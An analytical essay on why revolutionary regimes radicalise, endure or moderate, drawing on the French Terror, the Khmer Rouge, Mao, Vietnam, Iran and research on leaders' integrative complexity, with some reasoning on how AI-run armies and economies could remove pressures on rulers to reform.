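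Foreign threats helped start the Terror, since the Jacobins adopted many of their emergency measures while enemy armies were advancing. But the threat receded after the French victory at Fleurus in June 1794, and executions in Paris continued at a high rate for another month. In Cambodia too, the first purges did not closely match the danger from abroad. Arrests of eastern soldiers began around the spring of 1976, when Pol Pot reported that tension on the country's borders had eased greatly. The later threat from Vietnam was real, but Pol Pot had done much to create it.

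Factional struggle played a part in all three countries, perhaps most obviously in France, where the committee eliminated its rivals one group after another. Pol Pot had a similar motive. His army consisted of regional forces loyal to their own commanders, and he could hope to control those forces by killing the commanders. At Lushan, Mao may have cared more about the challenge to his authority than about the communes, which he had already started to reform.

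### Ideology against war, fear and ambition

The Khmer Rouge would probably never have ruled Cambodia without war. Vietnamese communists trained and equipped them in the early 1970s, and American bombing killed many villagers and angered others. But Pol Pot's circle had worked out some of their radical policies in a jungle camp in the 1960s, before the heaviest bombing. Vietnam's war was longer, and its communists had taught the Khmer Rouge much of their doctrine. Vietnam's government sent large numbers of people to re-education camps after 1975, but unlike the Khmer Rouge, it did not abolish money or empty its cities. The Vietnamese leader Le Duan shook his head when Mao asked him whether Vietnam could do what Pol Pot had done in Phnom Penh.

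War and communism together were therefore not enough to make a regime this extreme. Pol Pot also believed that revolutionary will could replace time and technical skill, so that a peasant with the right attitude could learn to fly a plane in three months. The Vietnamese communists were more cautious, but they also had decades of experience and a much stronger party organisation. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from Pol Pot's beliefs and how much from his inexperience. Some writers also cite culture. Chandler reports the anthropologist Alexander Hinton's view that Cambodian ideas about honour, obedience and revenge made followers more willing to kill. But earlier Cambodian governments drew on the same culture without doing anything similar.

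A struggle for power is a better explanation for Pol Pot's killing of regional commanders than for his letting people starve while fruit rotted nearby. Controlling food gives a ruler power, but he gains nothing from food that nobody eats, and starving workers grow less rice for his army. Short finds that when principle and practical benefit conflicted, the leaders chose principle regardless of the consequences. Their choices are fairly strong evidence that they were committed believers, at least in that respect, although they ate well themselves.

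Fear is harder to separate from ideology. The leaders do seem to have been afraid, but their doctrine helped determine what they feared. Someone who believes a plan is perfect and sees it failing has to blame an extraordinary number of saboteurs, while a less confident planner could suspect the plan itself.

Historians also disagree about which ideology was responsible. Kiernan blames the movement's chauvinist wing around Pol Pot, and the 1978 slogans about the Cambodian race support his view. Chandler sees an inexperienced communist regime that lost control while pursuing real and imagined enemies. He points out that most victims were ethnic Khmers and that racial language largely replaced Marxist language only towards the end. But hatred of Vietnam was much older than those slogans, and the regime had expelled the Vietnamese minority in 1975.

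All three cases are famous because they went so badly. They help explain how a spiral works, but not how often revolutions produce one.

### How the spirals stopped

The Terror ended when other members of the elite began to fear for their own lives. On 26 July 1794 Robespierre told the Convention that some of its members were conspirators, but he refused to name them. The next day deputies shouted him down and ordered his arrest, and on the 28th he was guillotined. Several of those who brought him down had carried out the Terror enthusiastically themselves, so they acted more to survive than out of moderation.

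Pol Pot made a similarly vague threat in December 1976, but nobody overthrew him. Robespierre's targets sat in one hall and could act together by voting, whereas Khmer Rouge commanders lived far apart in a movement obsessed with secrecy, and they disappeared one at a time.

Cambodia's Khmer Rouge regime fell only after Vietnam invaded with more than 100,000 troops on 25 December 1978 and captured Phnom Penh on 7 January. The regime had begun to soften a little during its last year. It gave the deportees political rights on paper, promised occasional days off, opened some primary schools and planned to bring back money. The number of prisoners entering S-21 also fell sharply in the last months of 1978. Chandler calls the reforms cosmetic and suspects that Pol Pot was not among the leaders who saw the need for them. They came when the regime needed its population's support against Vietnam,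 which a ruler with automated armies would not need.

Mao is the only one of the three leaders who retreated. From late 1960 his government allowed peasants private plots again, closed the communal kitchens and imported grain, and in 1962 he offered a limited self-criticism. According to Short, he accepted by the end of his life that the Leap had been a disaster. So a ruler whom nobody dares to remove can still give up a policy that is destroying his country. But Mao took more than a year after Peng's letter to retreat, while millions starved, and in 1966 he began the Cultural Revolution and turned on many of the colleagues who had repaired the damage. He had changed his policy and probably some factual beliefs about farming, but he still wanted permanent revolution.

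### What the Khmer Rouge leaders believed afterwards

The surviving leaders fled to the Thai border and fought on for almost two decades. In December 1981 they announced that the Communist Party had dissolved itself, but the same men remained in charge. At the time they were seeking an alliance with non-communist groups that would help them keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. Chandler writes that the party kept its communist name into the 1990s, which suggests that the announcement was mainly for foreigners.

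Ieng Sary, the former foreign minister and Pol Pot's brother-in-law, defected to the Cambodian government in 1996 with thousands of fighters. He received a royal pardon, and he and his followers kept control of Pailin, a district rich in gems and timber. He blamed Pol Pot for the killings and denied any responsibility. Years later he told Short that Pol Pot had a very simplistic view of things. He had good reasons to say so whether or not he believed it, so we can infer little about his values from his defection.

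By October 1997, when the journalist Nate Thayer interviewed him, Pol Pot had been out of power for 18 years and had less to gain from pretending. He was old and ill, and his own movement had put him under house arrest for ordering the murder of a colleague, Son Sen, who was killed along with his family. Pol Pot admitted that the movement had made mistakes, but he said his conscience was clear and still insisted that without its struggle Vietnam would have swallowed Cambodia. He also dismissed the S-21 prison as a Vietnamese invention.

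The most convincing change was in Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, a former mathematics teacher who had run the S-21 prison. He became an evangelical Christian in the 1990s, and after journalists found him in 1999 he talked openly about the prison. At his trial in 2009 he accepted responsibility for the deaths there and asked the victims' families to forgive him. The evidence against him was overwhelming and included his own notes on prisoners' confessions, so expressing remorse was also a sensible legal strategy. On the last day he surprised the court by asking it to release him. But he had converted before anyone caught him, when he was living under a false name and could have stayed silent. If his remorse was sincere, a man who had supervised thousands of murders came to reject them, but only many years after he had lost the power to order more.

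## How long revolutionary regimes last and whether they moderate

The Khmer Rouge lost power after less than four years because they provoked a war with a stronger neighbour. Most regimes that came to power in similar upheavals have lasted far longer. Communists ruled the Soviet Union for 74 years, and the revolutionary parties of China, Vietnam and Cuba are still in power.

Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of their book *Revolution and Dictatorship*, argue that these regimes last because they begin so recklessly. New rulers of a weak state would normally look for allies. Revolutionaries such as Lenin and Mao instead attacked landowners, churches and foreign interests, and usually got a war in return. Civil or foreign wars followed 17 of the 20 revolutions in the book. A regime that survives such a war tends to come out of it with three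 strengths:

1. Its elite is cohesive, because people who expect their enemies to destroy them treat defection as treason. Trotsky despised Stalin, but he pledged loyalty to Stalin's ruling group even after it had excluded him.
2. Its army and police are strong and loyal. The revolutionaries built them from scratch and staffed them with their own fighters. Stalin purged 90% of his top officers in 1937 and 1938, and the army still did not challenge him.
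3. It has no organised rivals left, since the war gave it the excuse and the means to destroy other parties, landowners and independent churches.

Dictatorships usually fall through splits in the elite, coups or mass protest, and each of these strengths protects against one of the three.

On this account, early moderation makes a regime safer at first and weaker later. Guinea-Bissau, a small Portuguese colony in West Africa, became independent in 1974 under a revolutionary party whose moderates soon took control. They established friendly relations with Portugal and left the main economic interests alone. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), Way says that in the 1970s the country seemed more stable than Angola and Mozambique, where more radical parties faced insurgencies. But Guinea-Bissau's ruling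 party split, suffered a coup in 1980 and fell from power in 1999, while the parties in Angola and Mozambique still govern. Bolivia's revolutionaries also moderated, and the army removed them after 12 years. Algeria's revolutionary regime moderated and survived, but it went through palace coups and a civil war.

Radicalism is riskier in the short run. Military defeat ended four of the 20 regimes within about five years: Finland's in 1918, Hungary's in 1919, the Khmer Rouge, and the Taliban's first government in Afghanistan. All four ruled small countries exposed to foreign intervention.

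### The survival figures

Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020), in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, tested the theory on all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015, comparing those founded in a *social revolution* with the rest. A social revolution is a violent overthrow of a regime from below, in which the old state collapses and the new rulers try to transform state and society. This definition excludes Nazi Germany, because Hitler took office through existing institutions with the help of state officials. The results therefore cover only one kind of regime led by committed believers.

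Only 18 of the 355 regimes in the data are revolutionary. The governments of Finland and Hungary fell too soon to be included. According to Inkstick Media's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II*, the revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average, while the others lasted 15. Levitsky and Way estimate that 71% of revolutionary regimes survive for at least 30 years, compared with 19% of the rest.

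The 71% can be reconstructed from the book's list of cases. Four of the 18 regimes fell within 12 years, which leaves 14. The later comparison excludes Eritrea's and Rwanda's, which were less than 25 years old when the data ended. Of the remaining 12, only Guinea-Bissau's fell before its thirtieth year. The estimate is 14/18 × 11/12 = 71%. Adding Finland and Hungary would reduce it to 64%, and the early collapse of one of the long-lived regimes would have reduced it to 66%. So the exact figure depends on a few countries, but one or two of them can't explain the gap between 71% and 19%.

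Regimes might also last longer because their countries are rich or have oil. With controls for wealth, growth, population, and oil and gas production, a revolutionary regime was 74% less likely to fall in any given year. The supplement by Lachapelle and colleagues reports a coefficient *b* for each of many variations on this test. Revolution multiplies the yearly risk of falling by *e*ᵇ, so a coefficient of −1.04 means a 65% lower risk.

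| Version of the test | Reduction in yearly risk of falling |
|---|---|
| Standard controls | 74% |
| Finland and Hungary added | 65% |
| Regimes compared only with others in the same country | 79% |
| Six longest-lived revolutionary regimes left out | 53% |
| Four longest-lived left out, with controls for type of regime | 46% (not statistically significant) |

The last row shows the weakest result, but it comes from a harsh test. The test drops the longest-lived revolutionary regimes while keeping all the other long-lived regimes, and it controls for whether a party, an army, a monarch or one person rules. Revolutionaries often build strong ruling parties, and if that is how they stay in power, this control removes part of the effect the test is meant to find.

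### Criticisms and replies

Levitsky concedes in the interview that the sample is strikingly small, and that his account of how these regimes fall is close to speculation. The theory about early moderation rests on even fewer cases. Three countries moderated early, and one of those three regimes is still in power after more than 60 years.

Communism might explain the results better than revolution. Dimitrov (2023), reviewing *Revolution and Dictatorship*, notes that only six of the 20 regimes fully developed all three strengths, and that five of those six were unquestionably communist. He adds that most of the Soviet-backed regimes in Eastern Europe also developed them, without a social revolution, but Levitsky and Way exclude these regimes as foreign-controlled. But when Lachapelle and colleagues control for communism as well as type of regime, revolution still lowers the yearly risk by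 64% or 71%, depending on how they treat communist regimes that a foreign power installed. Revolution seems to help a regime survive, but Dimitrov may be right that communist organisation, more than war, produced the three strengths.

The evidence on armies is mixed. Revolutionary regimes faced a 43% lower risk of a coup attempt in a given year, which fits the claim that their armies are loyal. The supplement also uses similar countries to estimate how large six revolutionary armies would have been without a revolution. Cuba's army grew much larger than its estimate and Rwanda's slightly larger, but the armies of China, Iran, Cambodia and Nicaragua did not exceed theirs.

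Another possibility is that the regimes that survive war were already cohesive. Suppose five out of ten new regimes have a cohesive elite, and war destroys four of the other five. Five of the six survivors will then be cohesive, even though war made none of them more cohesive. This kind of selection can't explain much after the seizure of power, since war destroyed only four of the 20 regimes, but it could have had a large effect before then. The Chinese Communist Party was nearly annihilated in 1935, and many movements that were no less radical never won power and so don't appear in the data.

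A disciplined movement may be more likely both to win a revolution and to keep power afterwards. Levitsky and Way reply that revolutions happen where states are weak or have lost a war, conditions that normally make the next regime fragile too. They add that many of the victors were badly organised. Cuba's ruling Communist Party, for example, did not exist until six years after the revolution. This is a good answer for Cuba and Russia but a poor one for China and Vietnam, where the parties had fought for many years before they governed.

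### Economic reform and the claim to rule

Levitsky and Way count a regime as continuous for as long as one party, coalition or clique holds power, so Stalin's government and Gorbachev's belong to the same regime. A regime can therefore last for 70 years and still change. To judge whether revolutionary regimes moderate, it helps to separate their economic policy from their *claim to rule*, the part of their doctrine about who may govern and why.

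Vietnam's communists changed their economic policy and kept their claim to rule. By the mid-1980s food was short and prices were rising by several hundred per cent a year. At a congress in December 1986 the Communist Party adopted a programme of Doi Moi, or "renovation". Over the next few years it gave farming back to households, legalised private business and invited in foreign investors, and by 1989 the country was exporting rice.

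The party's veteran leader, Le Duan, had died that July, so the reforms were partly due to a change of leader. But his immediate successor, Truong Chinh, who was nearly 80 and had denounced household farming in the 1960s, now argued for reform. He had apparently changed his mind about what makes farms productive after two decades of disappointing results from collective farming.

Vietnam's Communist Party did not change its mind about who should rule. In 1990 it dismissed Tran Xuan Bach from the Politburo, its highest body, after he called for political pluralism. The 1992 constitution kept the party's leading role. Levitsky and Way cite an estimate that the country's intelligence agency used as many as a million agents, and they write that in the early twenty-first century opposition groups rarely mobilised more than a few dozen people.

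The reforms probably made the party's position safer, so economic reform can be a way for a regime to avoid other reforms. Less hunger meant one less reason to rebel, and growth gave the party a new argument for staying in power. Private wealth can finance opposition, but Levitsky says in the interview that regimes which co-opt business owners can coexist with capitalism for a very long time. Way adds that China's capitalists have an enormous stake in communist rule.

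Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985, weakened the Communist Party's own claim to rule. He reduced censorship and permitted competitive elections, and in 1990 the party gave up its constitutional monopoly on power. The Soviet Union broke up the following year. According to Anderson, a reviewer of the book, Gorbachev had hoped to fix deep political and economic weaknesses but unintentionally undermined the party. Way calls the collapse a suicide. The party was united and the opposition amounted to a few dissidents, so he thinks the regime could have lasted for a very long time. He finds Gorbachev's reasons a mystery. Gorbachev is the clearest case of a revolutionary regime's leader loosening its monopoly on power when no organised opponent could force him to. Rulers elsewhere could easily conclude that they should never do the same.

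### North Korea and Iran

North Korea had at least as much reason as Vietnam to reform its economy. In the 1990s a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people, and possibly many more. State rations failed, so people began to trade in markets to survive. The government legalised some of this trade in 2002, but in 2009 it issued a new currency and limited how much old money each household could exchange, which wiped out many traders' savings. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice.

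(Levitsky and Way leave North Korea out because the Soviet Union installed its government, though Dimitrov says that scholars usually consider it revolutionary.)

One likely reason for the difference is that North Korea still has a southern rival, whereas Vietnam's communists conquered theirs in 1975. North Koreans who traded and travelled freely would soon learn how much richer the South is, and might ask why they need a separate state. If so, the Kims resisted reform to stay in power, which is also why the Vietnamese party embraced it. The famine also suggests that economic failure does not force rulers to moderate if they can survive while their people starve.

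Iran's revolutionaries never tried to abolish private business, so they had less economic doctrine to abandon. They base their claim to rule on the principle that a senior Islamic jurist should have the final say. Beneath him, Iranians elect a president from candidates the authorities have screened, and presidents have differed a good deal over foreign policy and social restrictions. Way says that even the leaders of the 2009 opposition were loyal to clerical rule.

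War has changed Iran's policies before. In 1988 the supreme leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, accepted a ceasefire with Iraq that he had long refused, and compared the decision to drinking poison. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli air strikes killed Khomeini's successor, Ali Khamenei, and on 8 March a clerical assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to replace him. CNN's *Iran names slain supreme leader’s son as successor, in a defiant message* (2026) interpreted the choice as a decision to continue the father's hardline course.

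To preserve the office of supreme leader, the clerics also relaxed their ideas about who could hold it. The 1979 revolution had overthrown a hereditary monarchy, yet they chose the previous leader's son, Mojtaba Khamenei. CNN notes that he never reached the scholarly rank that many loyalists consider essential for the post.

Outsiders do not know how much power Iran's new supreme leader has. In July, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reported that he had not sent even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026), a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* reported that by late November he had still not appeared in public and the Revolutionary Guards, the force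 that protects the regime, had gained influence. On 26 November he issued a written message telling the Basij, a volunteer militia attached to the Guards, to extend its reach across Iranian society.

President Trump called the surviving leaders "very rational" and "not radicalized", but he had reason to present the war as a success. If the Guards now make the decisions, power may have passed from clerics to officers while the official justification for their rule stayed the same. Officers might be more pragmatic than clerics or more repressive, but less than a year of wartime rule is too short a time to judge.

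### A regime that AI protects

None of these studies tested what happens when AI protects a regime from war, revolt and economic failure, so what follows is inference. Most of the moderation described here came from rulers who feared for their position. A ruler who cares only about staying in power will reform if he thinks he has a 20% chance of losing it if he changes nothing and a 10% chance if he reforms. If AI cuts those risks to 1% and 2%, he won't. A committed believer, who dislikes reform for its own sake, would need an even stronger reason to reform.

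If machines could replace workers, economic failure would lose most of its power to make rulers moderate. Vietnam's leaders gave land back to households because they needed farmers to grow more rice, and farmers worked harder when they could keep what they produced. A ruler whose machines grew the food would gain nothing from such a bargain. He might, out of kindness, let people trade, but they could not force him to by working slowly.

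Automated forces would also make revolt less of a threat, and the threat would not grow again as the regime aged. Levitsky and Way think that ageing revolutionary regimes keep their informers but lose some of their capacity for massacre, because officers who did not fight in the revolution may be unwilling to fire on crowds. They cite an unpublished study that found Soviet forces used this kind of violence against protesters far less often from the mid-1960s, after the founding generation had died. Automated forces would still fire on crowds when ordered to after a new generation took over.

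The effect of removing foreign threats is harder to predict, because these threats have hardened regimes at least as often as they have softened them. Iran's rulers united under threat in 2026, and Cuba's kept a siege mentality for decades. Levitsky and Way find that this mentality fades as threats recede, and that the elite gradually comes to be held together by ambition and patronage instead of ideology. A regime that nobody could attack might therefore lose its zeal, unless its ruler invented enemies. But if he no longer needed his officials, their loss of faith would give him little reason to change anything.

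Gorbachev gives some reason for hope, since he allowed criticism and competition when no revolt was forcing him to. But he also wanted to rescue a failing economy, and AI might remove that motive. He came to power only because older leaders had died and his colleagues chose him, apparently without foreseeing what he would do. A ruler who used AI to examine possible successors' beliefs could prevent another such surprise.

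## How revolutionary leaders' thinking changes once they hold power

A revolutionary can win by repeating one demand until enough people join him. Once he governs, he has to feed the cities without ruining the farms, and reward old comrades who may be bad administrators. If this forces him to see several sides of a question, holding power might make him more open to correction. Psychologists have looked for this change by scoring what leaders said and wrote before and after taking office.

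They use *integrative complexity*, a score for how far a text recognises several viewpoints and connects them, whatever its content. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, describe a scale from 1 to 7:

| Score | What the passage does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Judges everything by one rule |
| 3 | Accepts at least two viewpoints or considerations as legitimate, but does not connect them |
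| 5 | Connects them, for example through a trade-off or a compromise |
| 7 | Explains the connections by a more general principle |

Passages in which the next level is only implicit score 2, 4 or 6. Suppose two members of a revolutionary government are discussing the landlords' estates:

- "The landlords are thieves, and anyone who wants to wait before taking their land is a thief too."
- "If we take every estate this spring, the peasants will trust us but half the pumps will stop, so we should start where peasants can already run the pumps and train people for the rest."

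The first would score 1. The second would score about 5, because the speaker weighs the peasants' trust against the harvest and finds a plan that serves both.

Researchers usually choose at least five paragraphs at random for each person in each period and average the scores. According to Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, they also remove as many clues to the speaker and date as they can and shuffle the paragraphs. A second coder then rescores some of the paragraphs.

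### Revolutionaries who kept power

In 1976 the psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Dennis Rank applied this method to the letters and public statements of revolutionary leaders. According to Suedfeld and colleagues, the leaders who succeeded in the long run had moved from fairly low complexity during the struggle to higher complexity in power. Those who did not change in this way were more likely to lose their position or the respect of later generations.

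One explanation is that leading a revolution and governing reward different ways of thinking. Morrison (2023) associates low complexity with decisiveness, steadfastness and a closed mind, and high complexity with flexibility, a search for information and indecision. A guerrilla commander who sees merit in the government's case may hesitate when he needs to attack, but a finance minister has to see merit in other people's budget proposals to keep his allies.

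But success may also cause complexity. Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general in the American Civil War, had an average complexity score of 4.60 at the battle of Antietam in 1862. By Spotsylvania in 1864, with his army shrinking and short of supplies, his score had fallen to 1.50. It recovered as soon as he decided to surrender and stayed high for the rest of his life. A revolutionary who is losing a power struggle is under similar strain, so his simple language may result from his failure.

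Losing office could lower the score in another way, because people who attack a policy generally speak more simply than those who have to defend one. A revolutionary whose colleagues expel him from the government becomes a critic again, so his writing may become simpler. Researchers could reduce this problem by using only texts from the first months after victory, before anyone knew who would stay in power.

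Small samples are another problem. Suppose the scores of a leader's paragraphs have a standard deviation of one point. The average of five paragraphs then has a standard error of 1/√5 = 0.45, and the difference between his averages before and after taking power has a standard error of 0.63. Even if his thinking hadn't changed, his average score would rise by 0.63 points or more about one time in six. This matters less when researchers average over many leaders, but there haven't been very many leaders of successful revolutions.

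### Changed thinking or changed presentation

Elected politicians show a similar shift. In 1981 Philip Tetlock, who later ran the experiments on taboo trade-offs, compared American presidents' speeches before and after elections and found that they spoke more simply as candidates than in office. Scientific American's *Your Favorite Candidate Speaks Simplistically. That's OK for Now* lists eleven presidents in his sample, from William McKinley to Gerald Ford.

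Perhaps the leaders changed only how they presented themselves. A candidate may win votes with a slogan, but a president who has to defend a compromise benefits from sounding as if he has considered every side. Or perhaps their thinking changed, because a new president has information and advisers he didn't have as a candidate. Suedfeld and colleagues mention a third possibility, that campaigns exhaust candidates, who then recover afterwards.

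The presidents Tetlock studied made simpler statements again as the next election approached. They had presumably not forgotten what they had learned in office, so this is evidence against new information as the main explanation, but it is consistent with both presentation and exhaustion. In Canada, by contrast, the governing party's statements became more complex as an election approached and became simpler only once the campaign began.

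Private letters offer a better test of whether leaders' thinking changes, because leaders who simplify only for effect should do so in their public statements but not in their letters. Suedfeld and colleagues count two studies that found such a difference and three that did not, including Suedfeld and Rank's. This is some evidence that the revolutionaries' thinking really changed, but it is not conclusive, because famous people often expect their letters to be published.

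Speeches by Canadian members of parliament also suggest why office might change how people think. Members of the governing party gave more complex speeches than the opposition, but both sides' speeches became more complex when no party had a majority. They needed each other's votes, so they had to find policies both could accept. A revolutionary government that depends on generals, engineers and peasants is in a somewhat similar position.

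### Speechwriters, translators and computers

Many leaders don't write their own speeches. Suedfeld and colleagues reply that, at least for important statements, leaders usually edit the text, give the writer firm guidelines or choose writers who think as they do. This seems reasonable for Lenin, who wrote constantly, but less so for a head of state who reads out whatever his officials give him.

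Translation seems to be a smaller problem. Researchers have scored statements in Russian, German, Hungarian, French and Spanish, along with their official English versions, and found no significant differences between the two. Suedfeld and colleagues expect the same result for non-European languages, but they had no such comparison for Chinese, Arabic or Khmer, which many revolutionaries spoke.

Computers could score far more text, and larger samples would help. Suedfeld compared trained coders with Profiler Plus, a program that counts words such as "possibly" and "absolutely". Their scores agreed poorly, with essentially no correlation at high levels of complexity. He also tested both methods on statements by Mikheil Saakashvili, Georgia's president, before and during the 2008 war with Russia. Only the human scores followed the rise and fall of tension, though the program's designers meant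 it to measure stable personality, so this was a hard test. A modern language model might do better because it can take account of meaning as well as vocabulary, but researchers would still need to check it against trained coders.

### Complex speech with fixed aims

Both speakers in the example about the estates intend to take all the landlords' land. The second has thought harder about how to do it, and a landlord might find him easier to negotiate with over dates. But he gives no sign that he would reconsider taking it. A ruler's integrative complexity can therefore rise when he becomes more flexible about policy, even if his doctrine and basic values stay the same.

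In the sample passage that Suedfeld and colleagues give for a score of 7, the speaker, evidently a communist, says that a discussion will help the party "to further understand the economic laws of socialism". He relates the discussion to practical problems and to a general theory of how economies develop, but he takes for granted that the theory is true and that the party should apply it.

A high complexity score doesn't show that someone has good values either. Before the Civil War, American politicians who disliked slavery but wanted to preserve the Union scored higher than both abolitionists and defenders of slavery. Tetlock's explanation is that these moderates held conflicting values and had to think about trade-offs, while people on either side had one overriding aim. On this account, someone with a single sacred value will often speak simply, whether the value is freedom for slaves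 or the purity of the race. Neville Chamberlain showed more complex thinking than Hitler when they negotiated at Munich in 1938, but Hitler outmanoeuvred him.

Low complexity does not always indicate a closed mind. Gorbachev's complexity fell as his economic and political troubles at home grew, yet he loosened his party's monopoly on power more than any other Soviet leader. Saddam Hussein's complexity rose and fell with his fortunes after he invaded Kuwait in 1990, so a single score would have been a poor guide to how flexible he generally was.

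Revolutionaries do not necessarily grow gentler as they learn to govern. Kim (2016) found an association between revolutionary leaders and mass killing that instability after revolutions does not fully explain, and points to ideologies that exclude whole groups of people. A ruler may weigh several considerations in a speech on the grain supply and still want certain people killed.

### Power and advice

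Experiments on advice give a less hopeful picture of power. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) report four studies of whether power makes people less willing to revise their judgements. In three of them, participants estimated some quantity, saw another person's estimate and could then change their own. The researchers measured the weight that people gave to the advice:

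weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who guesses $10,000, hears $20,000 and settles on $12,000 has given the advice a weight of 2,000/10,000, or 20%.

In one experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of coins in three jars. Each then wrote about a time when they had power over others, a time when they lacked it, or, in the control group, their recent meals. In another experiment, 126 students wrote about having or lacking power and estimated university tuition fees. Participants rated their confidence in their first estimates on a seven-point scale.

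| | Lacked power | Control | Had power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: weight given to advice | 28% | 26% | 19% |
| Coins: confidence | 3.90 | 3.96 | 4.32 |
| Tuition: weight given to advice | 25% | – | 19% |
| Tuition: confidence | 3.18 | – | 3.78 |

The groups' first estimates were about equally accurate, so those who remembered having power had no good reason to be more confident. Their added confidence explained part of the effect on advice in the coin experiment and much of it in the tuition experiment.

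Ignoring advice also made their estimates less accurate. In the tuition experiment, the advice came from earlier participants and was often wrong. The final estimates of people who had written about power were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the others, though this difference was not statistically significant. See and colleagues calculated that averaging each person's first estimate with the advice would have reduced the power group's error by $1,542 and the other group's by $498, a statistically significant difference.

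The remaining two studies measured how much power people thought they already had. Among 63 students, those who felt more powerful in their relationships gave advice less weight. In a survey of 208 people about to start a business degree, colleagues described those who felt more powerful as slightly less open to advice. This link appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how good a leader each person seemed.

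Most people already give advice less weight than their own opinion, and power adds to this habit. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets and found that people move 32% of the way towards advice that seems poor and 48% towards advice that seems good. Giving both opinions equal weight would mean moving 50%. Separate evidence also suggests that confidence plays a role. Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich (2018), in *Some People Heed Advice Less than Others*, studied 793 people and found that those high in agency, roughly assertiveness and ambition, took less advice because they thought themselves more competent. Such people may be more common among those who seek power.

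The participants spent only a few minutes remembering a time when they had power, which is very different from ruling as a dictator for twenty years, and nobody holds a tuition fee sacred. A real ruler might become much more confident than these participants did, because his courtiers praise his judgement every day. He might also become less confident if his mistakes lost him battles.

See and colleagues suggest that power might have less effect on whether people take advice if they hear it before forming their own opinion. An AI adviser could therefore brief a ruler on a new problem before he takes a position, but this would not help with a doctrine he adopted at twenty.

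### How both findings can be true

Research on complexity measures whether a speaker sees several considerations and relates them to each other, while research on advice-taking measures whether a person lets someone else's judgement change his own. A ruler could explain the case for and against collective farms better than any of his ministers and, for that reason, see no need to listen to them.

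In See and colleagues' experiments, both groups did the same task, and only their sense of power differed. Revolutionaries who take office gain power, but they also face new and harder problems and need cooperation from people who want different things. These demands could make their thinking more complex even while power makes them surer of themselves.

Selection may explain part of the rest. Suppose power makes seven out of ten new rulers simpler in their thinking and three more complex, and rivals then remove the seven. Every ruler who keeps power will have become more complex, although power had the opposite effect on most of them. The business survey fits this idea, since colleagues rated people who took advice as much better leaders. (The same colleagues gave both ratings, so they may just have thought well of the people they liked.)

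AI could remove some of the pressures that make rulers think in more complex ways. A ruler with automated soldiers and officials would need fewer people to agree with him, so he would have less reason to look for policies others could accept. But he would also be safer, and prolonged danger seems to make people think more simply, as it did with Lee. In one experiment, students wrote more complex essays for a reader they knew agreed with them than for one who disagreed. A secure ruler surrounded by supporters might therefore consider more sides of a question than a frightened one. If his thinking became simpler and more certain instead, though, no rival could replace him with someone who listened.

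## Whether committed believers or opportunists win absolute power

Power changes the people who hold it, but the struggle to get it first selects who those people are. Committed believers and opportunists each have some advantages in that struggle, and AI may remove more of the believers' advantages than the opportunists'.

### What each brings to the struggle

Trying to seize a state is usually a bad bet, because most plotters fail and many of them end up in prison or dead. Suppose a man would gain *G* by ruling, would lose *L* by failing, and succeeds with probability *p*. If he cares only about himself, he should try when

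*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

Someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning power has reason to try only if the prize is worth more to him than nine times what he would lose by failing. A believer counts the victory of his cause as part of the prize, and he may think it an honour to die for that cause, so he will try at odds that an opportunist would refuse. He may also keep trying for longer. The Chinese communists, for example, fought for more than twenty years before they governed the country.

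Believers attract followers who work for little pay and do not desert when the other side makes a better offer. Believers may also have few scruples, because they think the cause justifies what they do. This gives them an advantage over people who respect the law, but not much of one over opportunists, who also have few scruples.

An opportunist can ally with anyone and leave any alliance that is losing, while a believer who regards many possible allies as heretics has fewer choices. An opportunist can also change creeds. Slobodan Milošević rose through the Communist Party in Serbia and took up Serbian nationalism in the late 1980s, when communism was losing its appeal.

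The believers who win seem to be those who can act like opportunists when they need to. In Open Society Foundations' *Stalin/Putin* (2015), the historian Stephen Kotkin credits Lenin with both zealotry and tactical flexibility. In 1918 Lenin gave up huge territories to Germany to save his new government. Such a compromise can look just like opportunism from outside.

### Why people adopt extreme creeds they don't believe

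Rebel leaders may gain from an extreme creed whether or not they believe it. Walter (2017), in *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars*, asks why groups such as ISIS outcompeted moderate rebels in countries where most people rejected their aims. She thinks an extreme religious ideology helps leaders with three problems:

1. **Getting people to fight.** Everyone on the winning side benefits from victory, including those who stayed at home. Religious groups can promise fighters paradise and threaten deserters with damnation, and neither costs the group anything.
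2. **Knowing whom to trust.** Strict rules put off half-hearted recruits. Salafi jihadists, who want to restore what they see as a pure Islamic state by force, must give up friends and relatives who do not share their beliefs. A leader who lives by the same rules also looks more sincere.
3. **Promising not to steal.** People who have lived under corrupt governments expect the next one to be corrupt as well. A strict code, and followers who would punish a leader for breaking it, make his promises more believable.

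A moderate citizen may support extremists because he expects them to win and to steal less. According to Walter, the first leaders of ISIS included religious zealots, disgruntled tribesmen and members of Saddam Hussein's secular regime. The group enforced its rules unevenly, often more leniently when it was losing popular support.

Walter expects extreme ideologies to be most advantageous where many groups compete for the same supporters, where leaders and recruits know little about each other, and where few institutions restrain whoever wins. Her theory covers religious groups in civil wars and explicitly excludes Hitler, though she suspects it also applies to other struggles for power when change is rapid and the rule of law is weak.

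A leader's austere life shows sincerity only if an opportunist would not find it worth faking. Suppose that living strictly is a burden of 2 units to a believer and 10 to an opportunist. Only believers would live this way for a following worth 5 units, but opportunists would too for one worth 50. Austerity is therefore better evidence of sincerity in the head of a small sect than in someone who could end up ruling a country.

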